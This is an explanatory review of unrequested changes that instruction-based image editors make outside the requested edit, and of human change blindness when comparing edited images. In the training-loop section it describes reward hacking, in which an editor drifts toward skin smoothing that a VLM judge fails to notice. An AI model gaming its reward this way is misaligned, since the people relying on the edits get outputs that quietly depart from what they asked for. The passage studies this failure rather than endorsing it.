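# Human and model blindness to small unrequested changes in edited images

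## What counts as an unrequested change, and why editors make them

An instruction-based image editor is a generative model that takes a picture and a written request and returns a new picture. People use these editors to retouch photographs, recolour products and rework advertisements. The new picture usually carries out the request, but it often also differs from the original in places the request did not mention. Many of these differences are small enough to miss at a glance. Researchers study whether people and vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and answer in text) notice them, and what happens to an editor trained using a VLM's scores.

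*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of unrequested changes. A present-day editor asked to "add glasses" to a person can also subtly alter the person's hair and skin. In the other two examples, an editor asked to recolour a car redraws the background, and one asked to remove a sign shifts the lighting of the whole scene.

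### Requested, implied and unrequested changes

The glasses are a requested change. A shadow of the frame on the cheek would be an implied change, because real glasses would cast one in that light. The new hair and skin are unrequested changes, which are differences between the source and the edited image that the instruction neither asks for nor implies.

Implied changes make it hard to decide which changes count as unrequested. A new lamp should cast light, so part of the wall behind it should look different. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks each edit before accepting it, treats a request to replace a lamp as permission to change the lamp's pixels and, within limits, its shadow or reflection, but not a face, a caption or a distant object. The system represents the permitted area as a core mask around the object plus a halo for shadows, reflections and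 local light. Together they form the edit mask, the set of pixels that the instruction is expected to affect.

Some requests require changes beyond a halo around the edited object. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) collects 900 edits that test physical consequences. Removing an object should also remove its shadow and reflections. An added light source should cast light of the right colour and softness, fading with distance. A change of season or weather should alter the vegetation, surfaces and light across the whole picture. The 11 editors tested still had much room for improvement. An editor can therefore change too much or too little outside the named object. If a score penalised every difference there, an editor that added a lamp without lighting its surroundings would score better than one that lit them correctly.

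Removing a sign from a street scene should also remove its shadow from the wall, but it should not change the lighting on the rest of the street. Both changes affect brightness outside the sign, and neither is in the instruction. An editor can tell the correct change from the error only by knowing how large the sign is and where the light comes from.

Ambiguous wording can also make it unclear which changes were requested. Chen and colleagues show an example in which their own improved editor, asked to "Include a delicious cake", added a cake but replaced the dish that had been there. They call the request ambiguous but still count the result as a failure, though someone who read "include" as "serve instead" might not.

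Chen and colleagues identify unrequested changes in two steps. A VLM first lists all the visible changes that seem to fall outside the instruction, and a language model then removes those "requested or directly implied" by the instruction. The language model receives only the instruction and the lists, not the image, so it has to judge from a verbal description whether a darker patch of wall is a plausible shadow.

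The scoring guide in *MTEdit* (2026), a work on editing over several turns, gives a top mark of 10 for preservation when "only authorized changes are visible", and it requires the scorer to rely on visible evidence. A change that the scorer overlooks therefore doesn't lower the mark. The definition used here is stricter because it includes unrequested changes whether or not anybody sees them.

### How an editor regenerates a picture

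Older image software edits pixels directly, so whatever the user does not touch stays as it was. Most recent instruction-based editors regenerate the whole picture. FLUX.1 Kontext, from Black Forest Labs, is a well-documented example. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step process.

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns the source picture into a grid of latent tokens. Each token is a short list of numbers that stands for a small patch.
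2. The editor sets up a second grid of tokens for the new picture, filled with random noise. It places the source tokens beside these in one long sequence, together with the tokens of the instruction. Position labels mark which source token and which new token belong to the same place.
3. A transformer removes the noise in stages. At every stage each new token can draw on the instruction, on the source tokens and on all the other new tokens.
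4. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

This method copies no pixels from the source image into the output. The transformer generates the whole image from noise, even a patch of plain wall far from the edit, and uses the source only as a condition.

The training objective does not single out the wall either. During training, the editor receives a blend of the correct target latent x and noise ε, z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t sets the share of noise. It has to predict the difference ε − x, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction over the whole latent. An editor trained this way learns to copy because copying is usually right in the training pairs, but it has no rule for where it must copy.

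*Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames this missing rule for much of what goes wrong. It says that editors of this design treat all parts of the picture as "equally mutable". In one of its examples, Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor of the same general type, added an object as asked but also beautified a person's face. In another, it removed an object and moved an elephant.

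Compression adds its own error. Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 photographs through the FLUX autoencoder and back without editing them. The typical error was about 3% of the full brightness range, which corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 31.1 decibels, on a logarithmic scale where higher means closer to the original. The other four autoencoders in the comparison did worse, the weakest at 25.0 decibels, or nearly 6%. These losses build up over repeated use. *REED-VAE* (2025) reports that repeatedly encoding and decoding a picture, without any edit, produces artefacts similar to those of repeated editing.

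The decoder can also spread a change. Chen and colleagues point out that it is a deep and strongly nonlinear network, so changing even a few latent numbers may affect a broad area of the picture. An editor can therefore keep most of the latent code fixed and still alter much of the picture.

In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang and colleagues measured the total change outside the area to be edited. They ran Qwen-Image-Edit once on each of 1,053 test edits with hand-drawn masks, and compared the area outside the masks with the source. At 512 by 512 pixels the match was only 12.1 decibels, an error of about a quarter of the brightness range. Resolution accounted for much of the error. On a subset of 160 edits, the match rose from 12.2 to 22.3 decibels (an error of about 8%) when the editor worked at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size it handles best. Pixel measures also count a slight shift of the frame as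 a large error, so 12.1 decibels need not mean that the scene looked very different. When the researchers fed each output back in for further editing, the match fell to 9.9 decibels.

The obvious remedy is to paste the edited pixels inside the mask onto the original image, which leaves everything outside the mask identical to the source, bit for bit. Several companies now sell something similar, by their own account. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a "pixel restoration" feature in October that, according to the company, preserves unedited regions exactly. Such a feature would be of little use if the generator already returned those regions unchanged. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, announced an option to brush over the area to be changed, and the company promises that everything outside it stays intact. For edits by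 text alone, it promises only that the model preserves "surrounding details such as labels and composition". Ideogram, which released version 4.6 of its editor in November 2026, also advertises edits that leave the rest of the image untouched and offers an optional mask.

Using a mask mostly shifts where unrequested changes occur rather than preventing them. A mask that is too tight cuts off the lamp's light at the edge, while one that is too loose includes things that should have stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues found that masked editing still changed the face or text on 48% of turns where a face or piece of text lay next to an automatically drawn mask.

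Some editors avoid regeneration altogether, but they can do far less. The method in *Per-Light Reshading Learned from Single Images* (2026) separates a photograph into surface colour and the contribution of each light. To dim or recolour a lamp, it changes that lamp's contribution and multiplies the result by the surface colour. It cannot invent or delete an object, but it also cannot add glasses when a user asks for them.

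### Execution, preservation and the training loop

An edit should carry out the instruction fully (execution) and keep everything the instruction leaves alone (preservation). Papers use different names for these goals, and *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls them instruction following and visual consistency. In its example of replacing a cotton shirt with a silk one, the new shirt needs the texture and sheen of silk, while the wearer's identity, the background light and the layout of the scene must stay the same. The benchmark scores visual quality separately because an attractive picture can fail at both execution and preservation.

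An editor can easily preserve the source image or carry out the requested edit if it doesn't have to do both. It could return the source untouched, or respond to a request for glasses by painting a new portrait of someone wearing them. In existing models, He and colleagues observe, better instruction following tends to come with worse preservation. A single overall score hides this tradeoff, since a large gain on the requested object can outweigh a small shift in someone's face.

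The distinction matters most when the scores serve to train the editor. A common method is reinforcement learning, and the version that Chen and colleagues apply to FLUX.1 Kontext shows the usual loop. The editor receives a source picture and an instruction and produces a group of candidate edits, which differ because each one starts from different noise. A judge, here a VLM, examines every candidate and gives it one reward for execution and another for preservation. The training procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

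advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It does this for the two rewards separately, combines the results, and adjusts the editor so that candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted editor. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) also treats editing and preservation as separate training objectives.

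Suppose four candidates for "add glasses" receive preservation rewards of 6, 6, 8 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training shifts the editor towards edits like the last two. Suppose instead that two of the candidates have smoothed skin, but the judge misses it and gives all four an 8. Every reward then equals the mean, so every preservation advantage is zero and only the execution rewards affect training. If the smoothed faces also earn better execution scores, the editor drifts towards smoothing. This is one way to arrive at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose.

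### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A good deal therefore depends on what a judge can see, and the same goes for a rater, a person who scores or compares edited images. Psychologists measure this kind of ability with signal detection theory. The experimenter shows pairs of pictures, some with an unrequested change and some without, and asks each time whether there is one. A "yes" to a changed pair is a hit and a "no" is a miss. A "yes" to an unchanged pair is a false alarm. The standard measure of sensitivity combines the two rates of saying "yes":

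d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The theory assumes that every pair gives the observer some impression of difference, and that the observer says "yes" when this impression exceeds a threshold. The impression varies for both changed and unchanged pairs, but is stronger on average for changed ones. In the simplest version of the theory, d′ is the distance between the average impressions for changed and unchanged pairs, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart.

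Two raters can detect changes equally well even if one has many more hits, because that rater may be readier to say "yes". Suppose one rater has 60% hits and 10% false alarms. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.53. A second rater has 90% hits and 40% false alarms. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is again about 1.53.

Measuring d′ helps to separate three cases that look alike in a table of scores. Someone who fails to see changes has a low d′. Someone who sees them but reports only the glaring ones has few hits and few false alarms, and their d′ can still be high. Someone may also see a change and not mind it, which d′ doesn't measure because it is a matter of preference. When asked which of two edits is better, a rater may notice the smoother skin and choose that edit because of it, giving the same answer as a rater who noticed nothing.

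A test that contains only changed pairs gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate, and calculating d′ requires both. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 100% on such a test. A score of 60% could come from the first rater above, or from one who says "yes" to 60% of all pairs regardless of content and so has a d′ of zero.

Unchanged pairs, meaning those with no unrequested changes, are hard to get because an editor that regenerates the whole picture almost never produces one. The experimenter has to make them, for instance by using a mask to paste the edited region into the source image. These pairs must still include the requested edit and its implied effects. If the request was to add glasses and they appeared only in the changed pairs, a rater could score perfectly by looking for glasses.

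## How people fail to see changes between two pictures

People who compare two pictures often miss a difference that looks obvious once somebody points it out. Psychologists call this change blindness. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) describes an early study in which experimenters altered photographs just as a viewer's eyes jumped from one point to another. Half of the viewers did not notice when two cowboys swapped heads.

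Experiments of that kind needed cameras that tracked the eye a thousand times a second. Ronald Rensink, a psychologist at a laboratory funded by the carmaker Nissan, could not afford them and tried a short blank screen instead. In *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, Rensink (2018) recalls hoping the blank would delay people in noticing the change by about a second, but the first colleague to try it took much longer.

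### The flicker experiment

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) used 48 colour pictures of real-world scenes. They made a second version of each picture in which one object appeared, disappeared, changed colour or moved. The changes were large. For example, a prominent object might turn from blue to red.

The screen showed the original picture twice, then the altered version twice, each time for 240 milliseconds followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. The picture therefore switched every 640 milliseconds. This cycle repeated until the viewer pressed a key or 60 seconds had passed. Viewers then had to say what kind of change they had seen and which object it affected, which made lucky guesses unlikely. They knew what kinds of change to expect and had practised on six examples. Ten people took part in each version of the experiment.

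The researchers also wanted to know whether an object's importance affected whether people noticed changes to it. They asked five other people to describe each scene briefly. They classed an object as being of central interest if at least three of the five mentioned it, and as marginal if nobody did.

Viewers needed an average of 17.1 alternations between the two pictures, or 10.9 seconds, to find a change to a marginal object. They found changes to central objects in 7.3 alternations, or 4.7 seconds, even though the marginal changes covered over 20% more area on average. Viewers took 16.2 alternations to notice that a railing behind two people had moved, but only 4.0 to notice that a helicopter in another picture had moved about as far. Some viewers needed more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds, for some pictures.

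The researchers ran three controls to narrow down the cause. The changes were not too faint to see, because viewers found them after 1.4 alternations, or 0.9 seconds, when the blanks were removed. Without the blanks, changes to marginal objects also no longer took significantly more time to find than changes to central ones.

Viewers might also have had difficulty because each picture appeared for only 240 milliseconds, while earlier work had estimated that storing a picture takes about 400 milliseconds. To test this, the researchers replaced the blanks between identical pictures with the picture itself, so that each version stayed on the screen continuously for 560 milliseconds. Search times did not differ significantly from those in the original experiment, so a lack of time to store the pictures could not explain the difficulty.

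The researchers also tested whether the flicker had made objects hard to see, by showing a word or two before each trial that named a part of the scene. Correct cues made viewers much faster, whereas they would have helped little if the objects had been hard to make out. When the cues were always correct, the difference in speed between central and marginal objects was no longer significant. This suggests that viewers had not found changes to central objects faster because of eye-catching colours or shapes alone. Cues that named the wrong part slowed viewers slightly, but not significantly.

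Rensink and his co-authors concluded that people see an object change only while giving it focused attention. A viewer who does not know where to look must check the scene item by item, starting with whatever seems interesting.

### How a change loses its signal

Viewers don't normally have to search this way. A sudden change in a still scene produces a brief local signal, called a transient, which is similar to that from a moving object and draws attention to the spot. A blank screen produces transients everywhere at once, so the one from the change no longer stands out. A rapid eye movement smears the whole image on the retina and has a similar effect.

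Blinks also hide the transient. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, reused the flicker pictures but switched them whenever the viewer blinked. Ten viewers searched for changes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They usually found changes to central objects at the first blink. For marginal objects, the most common outcome was finding nothing within 15 blinks or 48 seconds.

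The eye tracker also showed that viewers missed the change more than 40% of the time even when their eyes rested within one degree of the changing object. This estimate is rough because the researchers had to discard 64 of 480 trials, but it suggests that a record of where raters look cannot prove what they saw. O'Regan and his co-authors propose that people attend to particular aspects of a scene and can look at a spot without processing everything there. If so, someone could look straight at a face to judge a new pair of glasses and not take in the texture of the skin.

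People can miss a change even when the interruption doesn't cover it. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996), in *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible*, altered a prominent object in a picture every 6.2 seconds. At the same moment, six small shapes resembling mud splashes appeared elsewhere in the picture for 80 milliseconds. Each was about a tenth as wide as the picture, and none hid the altered object. Viewers detected the changes immediately when there were no splashes, but with splashes the object had to change several times, and sometimes many more, before they noticed. Splashes seem to be a weaker disruption than a blank screen, since viewers tend to need fewer alternations with them, according to Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*.

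A requested edit might hide smaller changes the way a splash does. If a portrait switches to a version with glasses, the glasses produce a strong transient, which could draw attention away from a smaller change in the hair. The splash experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because its viewers had no requested change to look at.

Simons and his co-authors removed the interruption and weakened the transient by making the change gradual. Over 12 seconds, an object faded into or out of a photograph in 144 small steps. The viewers knew that an object would appear or vanish, watched throughout, and then clicked where they thought it had happened. They located 64.3% of the changes. Another group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a quarter-second blank, then the second picture, and located 57.4%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers swapped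 the pictures instantly, with no blank, viewers located 97%.

In a second experiment, objects changed colour instead, and viewers found more of the changes with a blank than with a slow fade. With an instant swap, they found 92% of the changes. Slow fading hides a change well even from people who are watching for it. Repeated editing can hide a change in a similar way if each round shifts a colour slightly and the user compares each result only with the one before.

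### A change of person

Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, tested people who had no reason to expect a change, unlike the viewers in these experiments, who were searching for changes on a screen. An experimenter with a map asked 15 pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds of each conversation, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who went on with the conversation. The two experimenters wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about 5 centimetres.

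Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the switch. All seven were students about the same age as the experimenters, while those who missed it were roughly 35 to 65. Simons and Levin suspected that people look more closely at the individual features of members of their own social group. They repeated the experiment on 12 students, with the experimenters dressed as construction workers. Four students reported the switch when asked whether they had seen anything unusual, and five missed it entirely. One student explained that she had just seen a construction worker and had not noticed the individual.

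The remaining three said they had noticed nothing unusual, then claimed to have noticed the switch when the experimenter asked about it directly. None of them could accurately describe a difference between the two men. Simons and Levin think these students probably missed the switch and said yes because the question prompted them to. A rater asked whether an editor changed the background could also say yes without having seen a change. A description of the change is better evidence of what the rater saw than a yes.

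### Which changes people miss most

The flicker experiment showed that people are slow to find changes to unimportant objects. Zuiderbaan, van Leeuwen and Dumoulin (2017) found in *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance* that importance and visual strength can reinforce each other. They measured how much each change altered local contrast, which is the variation in brightness around a point relative to the average brightness there. For importance, they used outlines that five people had drawn around the parts of each picture they thought mattered. They then split 108 pairs of greyscale pictures into four groups, keeping the size and position of the changes similar across groups.

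Sixty people searched for the changes in a flicker task. When both the contrast change and the importance were low, the median search took 7.1 seconds. High contrast change alone reduced it to 5.5 seconds, and high importance alone to 5.3. When both were high, the median fell to 1.9 seconds, a larger reduction than two independent cues would produce. The effect of importance is less certain than that of contrast, because it narrowly missed significance when the researchers ranked the pairs instead of splitting them into high and low. Viewers found 97% of the changes, but they had up to four minutes for each.

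By this measure, a slight shift in the tint of a plain background wall should be among the hardest changes to find. It is harder to predict how easily people would notice smoothed skin, because smoothing alters contrast only a little but affects a face, which people usually care about. Zuiderbaan and her co-authors left out all pictures with people in them, so their data don't show how noticeable smoothed skin is.

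Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, tried to predict how long a colour change would take to find. They recoloured one object in each of 100 cartoon scenes. The median colour difference was 5.3 units, on a scale where one unit is about the smallest difference that people can see. In a flicker task with a limit of 60 seconds, they collected search times from 60 people, after excluding six for poor performance. Their model adds up three weighted features:

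predicted search time = b₁ × change magnitude + b₂ × salience imbalance + b₃ × experience

Change magnitude is the average colour difference over the pixels that changed. Salience imbalance is meant to capture whether the change makes part of the picture more eye-catching. To calculate it, the researchers describe each picture as a sum of wave patterns and count how many waves switch sign between the two versions. Experience reflects how many pairs the viewers had already seen. The researchers fitted the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ to part of the data and tested them on the rest.

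The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the pairs' most common search times, and the three features separated easy pairs from hard ones with 85% accuracy. The correlation with a single person's search times was only 0.29, and even for the most common times the typical error was nearly 15 seconds. Some of the spread in search times comes from differences between people. The slower viewers were 38.6 years old on average, and the faster ones were 29.1.

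Two of the features were related to search time in unexpected ways. Larger colour differences went with longer searches, perhaps because the measure ignores the size of the changed area, so a strong change to a tiny object counts as a large one. Pairs shown later in the sequence also took longer, although practice should have made viewers faster. The researchers had deliberately shown some scenes earlier than others, so the later scenes may have been harder. As expected, greater salience imbalance led to shorter searches. According to Le Moan and Pedersen, salience imbalance also helps to predict how people rate image quality when they compare pairs, and other researchers have used it to construct pairs of a chosen difficulty.

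*A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing* (Attwood, Kennard and colleagues, 2018) reports a study at the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford that used 12 pairs of objects, such as prints, tiles and silverware. The makers had meant the objects in each pair to look alike, but manufacture and wear had left differences between them. Half of the 62 participants looked at the objects directly, and the other half watched live video from cameras worn on the first group's heads. Participants saw each object for one second and then wrote down any differences they had noticed. A pair counted as detected if the participant listed at least one correct difference.

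Each group completed 359 valid trials. Those who looked directly missed the change in 42.6% of trials and those who watched the video missed it in 47.4%, for a combined rate of 45.0%. The difference between the groups was not significant. Little can be concluded from the combined rate alone, because the researchers had chosen the viewing time so that people would miss about half the changes. In pilot trials with photographs, viewers missed 57% of pairs after quarter-second looks, but only 15% after five-second looks.

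The variation in miss rate between pairs, from 4.8% to 83.3%, is more informative because the viewing time was the same for all of them. Nearly everyone saw that two star-shaped tiles differed, because one had lost a point and their central designs differed. Most people missed that the winged figures on two Greek oil flasks held different objects, and 79% missed slight differences of hue in the border and text box of two Japanese prints. Attwood and his co-authors attribute the pattern mainly to the area and contrast of the differences, but they could not separate these two causes with only 12 pairs. Every pair differed, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

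### Overconfidence about noticing

Most people expect to do much better than this. Simons and Levin described the door experiment to a class of 50 psychology students and asked who would notice the switch. All of them said they would. Rensink recalls that some reviewers of the flicker paper thought the effect was impossible because an observer would always notice a large enough change.

People also misjudge what makes changes hard to notice. In the study *Change blindness blindness*, participants missed more changes when they were not looking for them than when they were. The difference was greatest in complex scenes. Yet participants predicted that they would detect just as many changes either way.

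This mistake could matter to anyone who uses an image editor. A user who asks the editor to add glasses and then checks only the glasses will miss more of the other changes. If that user also believes that any other change would have caught their eye, they have little reason to look for one. Simons and Rensink suggest that the same belief may contribute to car accidents in which drivers look at something and fail to see it.

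### What happens to the first picture

Researchers broadly agree that seeing a change requires attention, but they disagree about what happens to the details of the first picture that the viewer did not attend to.

According to the sparse representation account, viewers never store most of those details. O'Regan, Deubel and their co-authors argue something similar, that the mind keeps essentially only the few aspects of a scene that a person has attended to and needs little more, because people can look again whenever they want a detail. Change blindness made the sparse representation account popular, and some researchers went on to claim that people have hardly any internal picture of the world.

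According to the fast forgetting account, viewers do take in the details but lose them almost at once. Rensink and his co-authors suggested in 1997 that each new image overwrites whatever the viewer has not attended to. Their evidence was that an 80-millisecond blank is enough to cause change blindness, although a visual trace of a picture can last about 300 milliseconds. If that trace had survived the next picture, a moved object would have appeared double and been easy to spot. In a follow-up, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark varied the type of interruption and whether viewers saw the picture beforehand. They concluded that early visual representations are volatile.

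A third account is that viewers keep the details but fail to compare them. According to Simons and Rensink, the comparison may be too slow for the time available, or the task may never prompt it. The details may also be in a part of the visual system, or in a form, that the comparison process cannot use. No experiment up to 2005 had ruled out these possibilities, so in their view change blindness could not prove that the details were missing. They mention people who failed to see a building fade from a photograph over 12 seconds, but realised it had gone when they saw the first picture again. These people must have stored something about at least one of the pictures.

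That example counts against the strongest version of the sparse account. In the 2018 article, Rensink writes that he and his co-authors never held that version. Their 1997 paper assumed a dense, short-lived image in early vision but barely discussed it, so some readers thought they denied it. He adds that change blindness reveals limits on how people represent change, but little about how they represent a static scene.

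People may also detect some changes without consciously seeing them. Simons and Rensink describe observers who have a gut feeling that something has changed before identifying the change, though they call the idea controversial. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri apply strict criteria to claims of detection without awareness. If such feelings are real, a rater could give an edit a lower score without being able to name the fault.

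### Looking back and forth between two still images

Someone checking an edit can usually look back and forth between the two pictures for as long as they like. This removes the time pressure of the museum study, but it doesn't restore the transient. Because the pictures are in different places, nothing changes where the viewer is looking, and every comparison involves an eye movement.

If viewers' mental representations are sparse, they remember only a few attended items from each glance to compare with the other picture. Finding a change should then take longer when the scene has more items, and a long look at the whole picture should help little. Viewers should eventually find any visible change if they compare the pictures patch by patch, but they may never find it if they look only at the interesting parts.

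Fast forgetting predicts a similarly slow search, but for a different reason. The details are available while the viewer looks at the first picture, but the second picture overwrites them. A quicker eye movement would not prevent this, since even an 80-millisecond gap is too long. A pointer shown after the first picture disappears and before the second appears should help, because the viewer could still attend to the right part of the fading memory. The same pointer would come too late if the viewer had stored almost nothing.

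Instructions matter most under the failed comparison account. A viewer who has looked at both pictures and reported no difference may still remember the wall's colour in each, so a specific question about the wall should lead the viewer to notice the change without another look. Under the other two accounts, the question would help mainly by prompting the viewer to look at the pictures again.

All three accounts predict that viewers will do better when told where to look, as they did when given verbal cues in the flicker experiment. The accounts also predict that showing the two versions in the same place and switching between them without a blank should help, because this restores the transient. In the no-blank control, viewers found the change in less than a second. However, the method depends on the pictures lining up. An editor that regenerates the whole image can shift the frame slightly,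 which makes the entire picture jump at each switch, and Rensink lists sudden displacement of the image among the disruptions that cause change blindness.

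## What human raters catch when they compare edited images

People who rate edited images usually see the source and the result side by side, and compare one with their memory of the other. If change blindness affects this comparison, raters will miss some differences and score the edited image too high.

### Ratings that depend on memory

Le Moan and Pedersen (2017), in *Evidence of change blindness in subjective image fidelity assessment*, tested whether change blindness affects how people compare images. Participants judged how faithful an image was to its original, with varying need to rely on visual working memory. They judged significantly more severely when they hardly needed their memory. The researchers conclude that the usual side-by-side comparison limits people's ability to notice differences. The harsher scores don't quite prove this, because a difference that people notice either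 way may look worse when they can compare the images more directly.

The researchers also ran six similarity metrics, formulas that score how alike two images are. Five of them predicted the ratings significantly better when people relied little on memory. This makes sense because a metric is computed from both full images, with no memory involved. When a metric's scores don't match side-by-side ratings, part of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between the images that the raters missed.

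*Measuring the Effect of High-Level Visual Masking in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2018) studied high-level masking, a failure to see something that the eye and early vision have picked up, as in change blindness. It used priming, which means preparing people in advance for what they are about to see. Masking significantly influenced the ratings of half of the participants. On average, the influence was more than three times as large as the variation in one person's own ratings. Raters may thus differ a good deal in how much they miss, although the lack of a significant effect in the other half doesn't show that they were immune.

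*Subjective Image Fidelity Assessment* (2019) examined the distance between the two images and compared two levels of reliance on memory. People who judged mostly from memory tended to be more positive about images with compression, blur or gamut mapping, which fits colours into the range a device can reproduce. Blur and gamut mapping are relevant to unrequested changes because blur resembles the smoothed skin that editors produce, and gamut mapping can shift colours slightly.

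People can also miss a difference because it is too faint for anyone to see. In *High-Level Visual Masking of Image Compression Artefacts* (2020), researchers tried to separate this cause from change blindness. They placed patches of noise two degrees wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, in 23 natural scenes and measured how strong the noise had to be for people to detect it. They also analysed how often and how quickly people found the patches, and how visible the patches seemed to people who had been primed. A patch that is easy to see after priming but hard to find without it is a case of change blindness.

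In studies of image fidelity, the second image should match the first everywhere. Rating an edit is harder because the requested change may draw the rater's attention away from unrequested ones.

### Spotting an edit without the original

Several studies have tested people who see only the edited picture. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 people ten photographs each, of ten different scenes. Half of the photographs were originals. One of the researchers had altered the others by hand in one of five ways:

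- airbrushing, such as whitening teeth or removing wrinkles
- adding or removing objects
- distorting the geometry, for example by bending part of a bridge
- removing a shadow or changing its direction
- all four at once

Participants had no time limit and spent a median of 30 seconds on each photograph. They said whether it had been altered and, if they said yes, chose the altered part from a grid of nine regions. They correctly classified 60% of the altered photographs and 72% of the originals. Average accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, and d′ was 0.80. They located 45% of the alterations, while random choices would have located 24%.

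A second experiment used new photographs without compression and asked all 659 participants to choose a region, even if they thought the photograph was an original. They correctly classified 65% of the altered photographs and 58% of the originals, with a d′ of 0.56. They located 56% of the alterations. Choosing at random among the 12 regions would have located 17%, but participants' guesses on the original photographs weren't random and picked the relevant region 23% of the time.

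In 18% of trials with an altered photograph, participants correctly said that it had been altered but then chose the wrong region. These trials made up more than a quarter of the hits. In another 10%, participants said the photograph was an original but then chose the right region. Guessing explains most of these correct choices, so they are weak evidence of detection without awareness. Participants missed 35% of the alterations, and if they had then guessed the region correctly 23% of the time, this would have happened in about 8% of trials.

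Of the five alterations, airbrushing is the closest to the skin smoothing that AI editors produce, and participants rarely both detected and located it. Participants detected larger changes more often. Across the 30 altered photographs in the second experiment, the detection rate correlated at 0.80 with the average colour difference from the original, even though participants never saw the original.

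Nightingale and colleagues suggest that people compare an altered photograph with their expectations of how such a scene should look. This is harder than comparing an edit with its source, because many changes leave the picture looking ordinary. If an editor turns a cream wall pale grey, nothing in the new picture shows that the wall used to be cream. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a work on automatic edit detection, makes the same point about a detector that receives only the edited image, where a known change may leave no identifiable evidence.

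A rater who has both the source image and the edited one can see both colours, but has to remember one while looking at the other. Nightingale's task did not require remembering the original. Raters with the source should generally do better, but we can't tell how much better from the 60% and 65% hit rates.

Slight changes outside the edited area can help people recognise an edit, even when they can't see the original. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a photograph. The generator's autoencoder also slightly alters the rest of the photograph. The researchers made a second version of each image by pasting the original pixels back outside the mask. In a study with 153 people, accuracy was 63.8% for the ordinary inpainted images and 56.2% for the versions with restored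 pixels.

The inpainted content was the same in both versions, so the slight changes elsewhere must have given people some of their clues. They may have noticed only that the image looked a little off, without knowing where. The benchmark used older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and newer autoencoders may leave fainter traces.

### How raters label edit datasets

Many researchers pay people to rate edits and use the ratings to train reward models or test judges. These raters see the source image, but they don't all get the same question about preservation.

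For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings behind more than 200,000 preference pairs. Trained annotators gave each edit one score for instruction following and another for visual quality. Preservation counts toward the instruction-following score, where the guidelines list it as "Exclusivity" ("Avoiding unprompted changes to the rest of the image"), next to accuracy and completeness. Readers therefore can't tell from a 3 out of 4 whether the annotator saw a slight change in the background or the editor left out a small detail of the request. Only one annotator scored each image in the training data, while three scored each image in the benchmark of 500 groups of edits.

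*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed form. Three crowd workers who had passed a paid test examined each of 783 edits. The form showed the pictures before and after the edit and linked to decision trees that explained how to answer. Workers first judged whether the editor had followed the instruction. They then looked for artefacts, defined as "unintended distortions or anomalies in the edit", and classed them as significant or mild. Finally, they checked an automatically written description of the main difference and added any other differences they had found.

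The workers judged by majority vote that 38% of the edits had significant artefacts, 57% had mild ones and only 2% had none. They listed an average of six differences per edit. For the instruction "Let the floor be made of wood", they listed the new floor and five other differences, including a new door and a fridge that extended further down. They earned $0.70 per edit and about $18 an hour, which works out to a little over two minutes per edit. A badly drawn new object also counts as an artefact, so the artefact ratings don't measure preservation alone.

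*V-CAPE* (Melekhov, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2026) examines whether products stay the same across 40,000 image pairs. Half of the pairs show sofas that a generative editor moved from a furnished room to a plain studio background. The other half pair photographs of products in 19 further categories with computer-rendered pictures. Three trained annotators saw the source and the result, and sometimes a reference picture. They accepted or rejected the result according to whether the product had kept its shape, texture, colour and fine details, and gave a reason for each rejection. The background has to change in these edits, so background changes have little to do with preservation in the usual sense.

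In *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five trained raters scored each edit separately for instruction following, image consistency and visual quality. Image consistency measures preservation of the areas and elements that the instruction does not target, and penalises "unrequested alterations to the background and perspective". The five editors tested did significantly better at following instructions than at keeping edits minimal, and none met the standard on all three criteria for more than 22% of edits. Raters thus report many unrequested changes when they score preservation separately.

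| Dataset | Raters per edit | What they judge about preservation | Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
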